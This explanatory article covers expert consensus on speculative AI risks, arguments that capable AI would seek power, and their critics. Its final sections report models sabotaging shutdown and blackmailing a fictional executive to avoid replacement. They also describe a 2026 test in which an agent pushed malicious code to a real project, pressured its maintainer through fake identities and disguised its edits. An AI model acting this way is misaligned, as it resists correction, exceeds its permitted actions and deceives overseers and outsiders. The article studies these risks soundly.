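# Scientific Consensus on Speculative AI Risks, and How Policy Handles Them

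## What makes a risk speculative, and what a scientific consensus is

A speculative AI risk is a possible harm from artificial intelligence that nobody has observed in its full form, so people have to infer its likelihood from theory, partial evidence and judgement. The best-known example is that very capable AI systems could permanently escape human control. A few governments have begun to write rules to address that possibility, AI companies test their models for signs of it, and people on all sides of the debate appeal to what scientists believe about it. Whether scientists agree depends a good deal on what counts as agreement and which claim is in question.

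### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, uses *general-purpose AI* to mean models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, translate recipes and fix computer code, whereas a chess program only plays chess. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An agent told to arrange a trip might compare flights, fill in the forms and pay.

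*Misalignment* is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Researchers treat it as a matter of a system's *propensity* (what it tends to do, given the chance) rather than its *capability* (what it is able to do). In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, though it could presumably have reached the coin.

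*Power-seeking* is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with many goals. An agent with a long calculation to finish might copy itself to a second server so that nobody can interrupt the work. (The thesis that agents with very different goals would all tend to do this sort of thing goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

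*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. In the active form, the systems undermine control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them. In the passive form, people rely on the systems so heavily that they can no longer take the decisions back, even though the systems do not resist. For example, a finance ministry might let AI draft and approve its budgets for twenty years and have no staff left who know how to do it.

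An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid would qualify. Loss of control over an AI system is not necessarily existential. If a rogue agent could only be removed by scrapping a bank's entire computer system, that would be extremely costly, but humanity would carry on. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think the worst cases of loss of control could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

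### Speculative, unlikely, distant

Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The word "speculative" describes the evidence available for estimating both, not how large they are.

Critics often use "speculative" as a reproach and tend to group it with other adjectives. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that the field of AI safety has put "existential, long-term and speculative risks" ahead of more immediate ones. They may be right about the priorities. But "existential" describes how bad a harm would be, "long-term" how far off it is, and "speculative" how poorly it has been observed, and a harm can have one of these properties without the others. A crash is very unlikely on any given airline flight, yet investigators have studied the wreckage of many crashes and insurers can put a price on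 the next. The next great earthquake on a slow fault may be two centuries away, but geologists have dated the previous ones. In early July 1945, nobody had ever seen an atomic bomb explode, so the destruction of a city by one was speculative in the sense used here, even though it was about a month away.

Three AI harms show how the definition works. Deepfake fraud, in which a criminal imitates a relative's voice or an executive's face to get money, is plainly not speculative, even though its extent is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues call such misuse well documented, but add that there is little systematic data on how common or damaging it is.

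AI help with a pathogen is a mixed case, because the path from a chatbot to an outbreak has several steps and researchers have observed only the early ones. Models can supply information about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build a weapon. It is much harder to say how far material obstacles would still stop such a novice, and that part of the estimate rests on inference.

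An AI takeover, meaning active loss of control on the scale of a society, has never happened, but some behaviours it could involve have been observed. In one laboratory test, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave a false account of what it had done. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a takeover. They write that the evidence on risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

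Whether a risk counts as speculative depends heavily on the phrase "full form", which is imprecise. Deepfake fraud so widespread that nobody trusts phone calls any more has not happened, so it would count as speculative. It makes sense to apply the label only to a harm of a stated kind and size.

### When agreement is evidence

Here, scientific consensus means agreement among relevant experts that is explained by shared evidence and not only by shared background or interest. The explanation matters because people agree for many reasons, and counting how many agree doesn't show why they do. For example, Miller recalls in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that the Indiana House of Representatives redefined pi by majority vote in 1897.

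The mathematical case for trusting majorities goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one teacher, the majority is right only as often as the teacher, 60% of the time. And if the question is misleading, so that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, an independent majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Condorcet's theorem therefore justifies trusting a majority only if we already know that its members judge independently and do better than a coin toss, and Miller points out that it is unclear how to judge this in concrete cases. It is even harder to judge for a harm that has never occurred, because there is no record of past answers to score.

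In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed a different test in *When is consensus knowledge based?* He argues that an outsider who cannot independently check a claim, and knows only that the specialists accept it, may infer that it is probably true when knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. The outsider must therefore rule out other explanations. The specialists might have been right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a broken watch. A shared bias or misleading evidence might have led them all to the same mistake. Or they might have decided to present a united front despite disagreeing. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the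 public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller gives three conditions that together make such explanations unlikely.

- *Shared evidential standards* (Miller's term is "social calibration"). The parties must mean the same thing by their key terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. A United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994 produced a consensus document that, on one analysis Miller cites, worked because phrases such as "family planning" stayed open to different readings. People signed the same words without holding the same view.
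- *Converging lines of evidence.* The agreement should rest on varied methods whose results all seem to point the same way, with no contrary evidence brushed aside. If a thousand followers repeat what their guru told them, their agreement carries no more weight than the guru's word.
- *Social diversity.* Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, with epidemiology and chemistry both in support, and then the discovery that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the best explanation of the agreement has changed.

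All three are matters of degree, and none requires unanimity. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 95% chance of accepting a theory, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it.

Agreement among a varied group of people is not enough by itself, either. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival bacterial theory, accepted physiology made it hard to believe that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies had patented antacids to sell. These influences were largely unconnected, but they all favored the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial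 theory. Cases like this are why Miller wants to look at the evidence as well as the people who agree.

Other philosophers use different criteria. Jacob Stegenga thinks that rigorous methods of assessing evidence could serve the same purpose as social diversity, and that too much diversity can even be a hindrance. Miriam Solomon holds that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare, so lasting dissent is usually healthy. Miller returned to the question in a 2024 book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. One practical argument for Miller's view is that someone who cannot evaluate an experiment can often still find out who paid for it.

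Convergence is the hardest condition for speculative risks to meet, because one line of evidence, the record of past cases, is missing by definition. A consensus is still possible, but it has to rest on theory, laboratory work and modelling, which count as separate lines only if the experiments could have contradicted the theory. A poll showing that most experts share a worry would not make up for the missing evidence, since respondents may interpret the question differently and have unrelated reasons for the same answer.

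### Five things experts can agree on

Experts who "agree about AI risk" may be agreeing about any of the following:

1. Possibility: the harm could happen.
2. Mechanism: how it would come about.
3. Likelihood: how probable it is, over some stated period.
4. Priority: how much attention and money it deserves compared with other problems.
5. Response: what anyone should do about it.

In an invented case, a port city plans to let an AI agent run its cranes, locks and power supply, and asks four engineers whether the port could ever lose control of it. All four say yes. Two of them imagine that the agent, rewarded for moving cargo, learns that emergency stops reduce the amount it moves and finds ways to prevent them. The other two worry that in ten years no one will remember how to work the locks by hand. Asked for the chance of losing control within ten years, the engineers answer 1 in 10, 1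 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 50,000. The two who said 1 in 200 disagree about priority, because one thinks a closed harbour would ruin the city and the other would rather spend the money on the flood wall. One engineer wants the project stopped, one wants a manual switch that the agent cannot reach, one wants yearly drills, and one would do nothing yet. A newspaper could truthfully report that the engineers agree the port could lose control of the AI, but that report would omit their disagreements about how it would happen, how likely it is, how much it matters and what to do about it.

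Researchers can also agree on a later item in the list without agreeing on the earlier ones. Two people who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and 40% may both consider it a high priority, since even 1% is alarming for a harm of that size. Researchers can also agree on how likely a risk is but disagree on its priority. When O’Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, but the question was about priority. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" might still think extinction fairly likely.

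Bengio and colleagues find that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. They trace much of this disagreement to disputes about what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do and where people will deploy them.

### From Turing to the 2023 statement

The concern is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing warned, in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), that a thinking machine might come to think better than people do, and that people ought to feel humbled even if they kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Elsewhere that year Turing said that one should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) added a mechanism: a machine may act too fast for people to understand it in time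 to intervene, so before starting it they need to check that the "purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned, in lines that Gizmodo reprints, that a machine far cleverer than any human could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". It would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. None of these arguments could be tested, because no system was anywhere near capable enough. Rapid progress in AI revived the worry, and on 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety,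 an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, on a level with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with philosophers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The one-sentence statement makes a claim about the risk's priority and takes its possibility for granted. It includes no probability, remedy or mechanism, so a signatory afraid of a machine takeover and one afraid of terrorists with an AI-designed virus could both sign in good conscience. On Miller's conditions,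 it does fairly well for diversity of discipline and poorly for shared meaning. It may be unfair to hold one sentence to that standard, given its stated purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

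## The argument that capable AI systems would seek power

The 2023 statement did not specify a mechanism, but many people who worry about loss of control argue that almost any goal, not just a malicious one, would give a capable system reasons to keep operating, resist changes to its goals and gather resources. They argue that people would eventually get in its way. In this literature, a system's "goal" is whatever it chooses its actions to bring about, and the word does not imply feelings or consciousness.

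### From harmless goals to power

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) set out the modern form of the argument. Omohundro thought that even an AI system with a harmless goal would need careful design to be harmless. Suppose a system acts to get a high score from its *utility function*, a rule that gives better outcomes higher numbers. If someone rewrote the rule, the system would stop producing the outcomes that the old rule scored highly, so under the old rule it has reason to prevent the rewrite. It has reason to prevent damage to itself on the same grounds. Money, energy and computing power are useful under almost any rule, so the system would tend to acquire them too. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless designers counteracted them, but allowed that some exceptional systems would have reason to change their own utility functions.

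In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so we can't count on a very intelligent system to have goals we would like. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain means would help agents reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and would have to stop if somebody unplugged it.

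However, the argument does not quantify either the "wide range" of goals or "likely". Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also suspected that it projected human ambition onto machines.

### A theorem about shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined whether the tendency to seek power would appear in a mathematical model with no human psychology in it. Their model is a Markov decision process, a finite list of states with rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a score. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and an *optimal* policy collects the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues kept the states and the transitions between them fixed and studied what optimal policies would do under every possible reward function.

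A small example shows where their result comes from. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or continue and choose among k other outcomes. Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties never happen. Each of the k + 1 outcomes then has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the best. Shutdown is optimal only if its outcome is the best, so continuing is optimal with probability k/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 99. This probability rises with k because continuing gives the agent more outcomes to choose from, and the calculation does not assume that the agent fears death.

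The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Suppose continuing can lead to k = 3 outcomes and shutdown to one, and take any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and continuing is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and a few technical conditions hold. Since a model usually represents shutdown as a state with no way out, optimal policies for long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better not to run into a ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

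Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's current state, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, *R* is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and *V\** is the highest total reward the agent could expect from *s* onward. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages the result over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

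Optimal policies do not necessarily seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to more power than the other (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time.

The result rests on strong assumptions. It concerns optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas most real tasks are partly hidden and trained systems rarely act optimally. It also counts reward functions as if goals were picked at random, although they come from training. In the example with k = 3, if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and training adds 0.5 to the reward for shutdown, the chance that continuing is optimal drops from 75% to about 27%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They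 only conjecture that the argument extends from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecast requires more than a theorem about abstract agents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote out the missing steps and put a probability on each. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand well enough how gaining power over people would help those plans. The short labels in the table come from a critic of the argument, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

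| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but look attractive to deploy anyway | 0.40 | 21% |
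| 4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as very rough, and reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 that the overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising only the two premises at 40%, to 60% each, is enough to bring the product to about 12%.

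Instrumental convergence mainly supports premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, in certain storms, wrongly sends all the power to one of them. This behaviour is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it does not threaten humanity. The system becomes more dangerous if it also breaks into other computers to plan better, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith claims that sufficiently capable planners that misbehave in the first way will usually also misbehave in the second, but treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

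### Would anyone build such systems, and would they be misaligned?

Some critics reject premise 1. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for instance, argued in a 2022 book that machines will never rule the world. Carlsmith had doubts about premise 2, mainly because collections of specialised tools might handle most tasks without systems that plan. Companies have since put much effort into general-purpose agents, so that reason for doubt looks weaker now than in 2021.

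Premise 3 is harder to judge. People who accept it point to ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they want. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An agent may also learn a goal that works only in training, like the one that kept going to the coin's old spot after the coin had moved.

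Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in both ways but doubts that the errors scale up. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not a serious worry. The argument requires systems that care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would accept disempowering humans to achieve their goals. Thorstad thinks language models already understand human morality too well for this. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

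That is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent, which takes experiments to find out. A model could also understand morality without caring about it, as some people do. Thorstad (2024) makes this distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and says that anyone who thinks superintelligent systems would lack moral motivation has to argue for it. This seems reasonable, but it also seems reasonable to ask for an argument from anyone who thinks they would have it.

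Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%, partly because developers can train strongly against any power-seeking they can observe. If that worked, a misaligned system might know that power would help with its goal and still never consider plans to get it. Carlsmith thought this might be easy to train for, but said it sounded like "a delicate dance".

### Would they seek power?

Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire might help a philosopher with many projects, but that doesn't make the philosopher likely to try to become one, given the time it takes and the chance of failure. Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful, and Gallow thinks this doesn't follow. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be late if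 it stopped to hoard resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, and works out what it would be rational for the agent to do. For any two fully specified plans, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This is consistent with the 75% in the shutdown example. Shutdown has an even chance against each of the three plans "continue and take outcome A", "continue and take B" and "continue and take C", but the agent will continue if it prefers any of them to shutdown. Gallow describes a similar game, in which an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and agrees that the agent would very probably wait on the first day.

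Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave more choices for later. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple decisions, and a mild bias toward acts that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts that differ only in how much they leave to chance, the agent picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Without any bias, each probability would be one third.

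None of these is quite a bias toward power, or even toward survival. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more choices, an agent with random desires is likely to pull the trigger. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but it would still be foolish to bet on it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a different formal approach and reaches the somewhat similar conclusion that the claim about power-seeking contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

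Carlsmith had anticipated the point about billionaires, noting that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Human restraint depends partly on people having roughly equal abilities and living under laws, and a much more capable system might find that gaining power has few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few drawbacks is already assuming something about the system's desires. That is fair for harm to other people, which counts only for an agent that cares about them. It is less convincing for the chance of failure, which falls as ability rises.

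Thorstad separately objects that the theorem proves the wrong thing. An agent may keep its options open in order to help humanity or save the whales, and the theorem doesn't establish how much power it would take or from whom. Thorstad also argues that the counting is too easy to manipulate. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the earlier example, 97 sheep-counting outcomes against 3 others would give a 97% chance that the best outcome is in Dreamland. If agents behave that way, designers could easily remove the danger by adding such states. If agents would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which Thorstad finds more plausible, then counting states is not a good way to predict their behaviour.

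A defender of the theorem could reply that many goals depend on what happens in the outside world and hardly any depend on which sheep the agent is counting, so it makes sense to count the outside outcomes separately. But this reply assumes something about what goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed not to need such an assumption.

Thorstad's last objection is to the reshuffling of rewards. Someone who would help an old lady across the street, and would hate to rob her, is not merely lucky that those two values aren't swapped, because their upbringing did not assign values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't make them more dangerous either. Similarly, most reshufflings of a shutdown-accepting agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but this matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. Turner and colleagues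 say in a footnote that some reshufflings may be more likely in practice than others. The disagreement is about what training does, which their model leaves out.

A further doubt is whether trained models have stable goals at all. Much of the theory treats an AI system as an agent that scores outcomes and maximises the score, which is not obviously true of a language model whose apparent aims can change with its instructions. Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that even an agent with goals can be perfectly rational about means and still not preserve them. (Gallow, on the other hand, considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.)

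Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on utility functions and assumes only that systems plan toward objectives using a model of the world. That weaker condition is probably enough to cause trouble within a single task. A system told to finish a job by Friday has a reason to avoid shutdown until then, whatever its aims are the week after. A system with shifting aims seems much less likely to spend years working toward control of a society, so the possibility of shifting aims weakens premise 5 more than premise 4.

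### Would it end in catastrophe?

Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking so much that humanity permanently loses its own, and finds no good argument that AI systems would seek the latter. He illustrates the distinction with people, most of whom want a salary, though few would rob a bank and hardly any want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

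Carlsmith had doubts about premise 5 and gave it a probability of 40%. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. Smaller failures would probably come first, and people respond to frightening accidents. They cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and they have largely avoided human cloning. But the corrections might come too late if AI capabilities rose very quickly, or if careful companies kept losing business to careless ones. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years, until resistance was worth the risk.

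Few people dispute premise 6, and those who do mostly have philosophical reasons. They suggest that humanity's successors might be wiser than we are, or that very intelligent systems might all arrive at the right values. Carlsmith doubts the second claim, because a system programmed to lose at chess would not come to think it should win as it became more intelligent. Carlsmith also leaves open the possibility that people might one day choose to share power with AI systems, but objects to having this forced on them by accident.

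### The trouble with multiplying

Some people think Carlsmith's method makes the answer too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Cautious people don't like to write down very high probabilities, and every extra premise gives them another chance to lower the estimate. Someone who is 95% confident in each of six premises, but writes 80% for each, gets 26% overall instead of 74%.

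People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. In a world where misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, a good deal must have gone wrong with testing, regulation and international cooperation, so the chance that things get worse should be higher. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith was inclined to add a percentage point or two for such cases.

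As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. He also restated the premises as ways for things to go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. These checks are not very independent, since he chose all the numbers, tried to keep them consistent and had got used to the first set. Other biases could make the estimate too high. An argument with few premises can hide steps that all need to be true, and Carlsmith admits that most of the friends and colleagues who discuss these questions with him were already worried. It is hard to say whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

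### What experiments could test

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like that on any model they have access to. They can also measure what models can do, which bears on premise 1, though no current measurement can settle what will be possible by 2070. Checking premise 2 mostly requires watching what companies build and what customers buy.

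Experiments are most useful for testing premises 3 and 4. Researchers can give a model a task in a simulated workplace, tell it that someone is about to replace it, and see whether it interferes. They can train against such behaviour and then look for it in unfamiliar settings. They could also test the assumption that Thorstad disputes by training many models in slightly different ways and counting how many avoid shutdown. If more and more capable models kept accepting shutdown, even when it meant failing at their task and they had no sign that anyone was watching, the case for premise 4 would be much weaker. However, a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and results from today's models may not apply to far more capable ones.

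Premise 5 is about how whole societies would respond, and the only direct test would be the disaster itself. Past accidents and simulated crises give some indirect evidence. Premise 6 depends on what would make the future good or bad, which experiments can't settle.

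## What tests and incidents show about current models

Since 2025, researchers have run many of the experiments needed to test Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, and in July 2026 a routine test in Britain affected real people outside the test. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown, blackmailed a fictional executive and tried to deceive a real software developer. It is much harder to say how often models would do such things outside a test, or whether these actions amount to seeking power.

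### What a test can measure

The disagreement about loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe is largely about three factors: capability, propensity and deployment environment. Assessing each one requires a different kind of evidence.

Evaluators test a capability by asking a model to do something difficult and giving it every chance to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking ability by giving a model a simulated computer network and telling it to find a protected piece of data. AISI usually switches off the developer's safety filters first to find out the most the model can do.

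Evaluators test a model's propensity to misbehave by giving it chances to do so, without asking it to, and counting how often it does. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this as a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do. One success is enough to show a capability, but the rate of misbehavior can vary with the task, the wording of the instructions and what has already happened in the run. Evaluators therefore need a sample of situations that resembles real use, and nobody has a list of those situations to sample from.

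The deployment environment depends mostly on people, including which accounts and tools they give a model, who monitors it and how quickly someone can stop it. A model with a strong tendency to send threatening emails poses little danger if it has no email account. Evidence about the environment comes from audits, activity logs and incident reports.

### Shutdown and replacement in the laboratory

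Two experiments from 2025 get cited more than most. In the first, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. The instructions told them to allow this. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 runs out of 100. (With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.)

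Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous because they also told the model to finish the problems. When the researchers made it clear that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. So the 7% may reflect how o3 resolved a conflict between two instructions. But ambiguity can't fully explain every model's behavior. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues expanded the tests to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

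The rates also depended heavily on wording, and models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. That is odd whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or just following whichever instruction had the most authority.

The second experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

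In the experiment's comparison condition, the model faced no replacement and the firm's plans didn't conflict with its assigned goal. The blackmail disappeared, so finding a compromising email was not enough to cause it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to do such things cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large reduction but a poor result for a direct instruction. However, Lynch and colleagues wrote the scenario so that the affair was hard to miss and the model had few other ways to avoid replacement. They knew of no similar case in real use.

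### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI tested models' hacking ability on two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of these an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds.

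In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the test. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept) into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

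UK AISI made this possible by allowing internet access and turning off the developers' safety filters, so the rates don't apply to products the public can buy. Faulty instructions also contributed, because in some runs they mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden solution anyway in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. But AISI says the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded the task's limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

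AISI designed the exercise to measure capability, but it revealed a propensity because the environment let the model act on it. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with other incidents that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he said their common failure was a lack of monitoring.

### What changed the behaviour, and what didn't

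Researchers can rerun an AI incident, which they can't do with a human one. They can restart the model from a saved point, change a sentence in its input, and see what it does over many attempts. AISI and Anthropic both did this with Mythos 5, using simulated responses in place of the internet.

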